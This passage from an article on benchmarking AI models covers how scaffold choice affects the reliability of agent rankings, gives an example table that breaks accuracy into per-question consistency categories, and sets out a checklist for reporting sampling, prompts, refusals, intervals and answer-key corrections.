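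For agents, the main limit may be the choice of scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions, rather than the number of samples or questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and measured how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised these scores by at most about 0.10. A tester who wants to make a claim about the model would do better to add scaffolds than to add tasks.

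### A model table and checklist

A report can present the breakdown in a table like this one, which covers the two example models. The entries are what 50 samples per question would give if the tallies matched the true shares, with 95% intervals in brackets. A question falls in one of the two "consistently" categories if at least 90% of its samples agree. It counts as a split if the most common answer has no more than 70% of the samples that gave either of the two leading answers.

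| Out of 100 questions | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 73 (66–80) | 73 (72–74) |
| Consistently correct | 60 (50–69) | 0 (0–4) |
| Usually right, with lapses | 0 (0–4) | 100 (96–100) |
| Two competing answers | 25 (18–34) | 0 (0–4) |
| Scattered | 0 (0–4) | 0 (0–4) |
| Consistently wrong | 15 (9–23) | 0 (0–4) |
| Unlimited majority vote | 75 | 100 |
| pass@10 | 85 | 100 |
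| pass^10 | 60 | 4 |
| Samples refused or unreadable | 0% | 0% |

Readers also need to know how the tester arrived at these numbers:

- The number of samples per question, and whether it was the same for every question.
- The exact model version, date, temperature, reasoning effort and provider. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers, the scores differed, and one provider gave the same performance at all three reasoning levels because the setting never reached the model.
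- The prompt, and how many wordings and option orders the samples cover. Samples from different wordings should have separate tallies as well as a combined one.
- The rule for extracting answers and for deciding which ones count as the same.
- The cut-off for each category, fixed before the samples are drawn. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the same principle to minimum acceptable results, and keeps its measures separate instead of merging them into one score.
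- The number of refusals, unreadable answers and grading failures, and how each affects the score.
- Counts with intervals that come from resampling questions, or groups of related questions, and not single answers.
- The number of answer keys that reviewers checked, how they chose them, and the results before and after corrections. Wrong keys can distort reliability measures more than accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark, Princeton University's researchers found that agents' confidence matched their results better for nearly every agent once they removed tasks with known grading errors.
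- The tally for each question, listing every distinct answer and how often it occurred.

The per-question tallies are the most useful data to release, because readers can apply other cut-offs to them, compute pass@k for any k up to the number of samples, and update the results when someone corrects a key. For 198 questions, they fit in a small spreadsheet. If the benchmark is private, the tester can replace the questions with numbers and the answers with labels such as "keyed answer", "wrong answer 1" and "wrong answer 2". Readers then couldn't check the keys, but they could still see whether the model repeats one mistake or makes many different ones.
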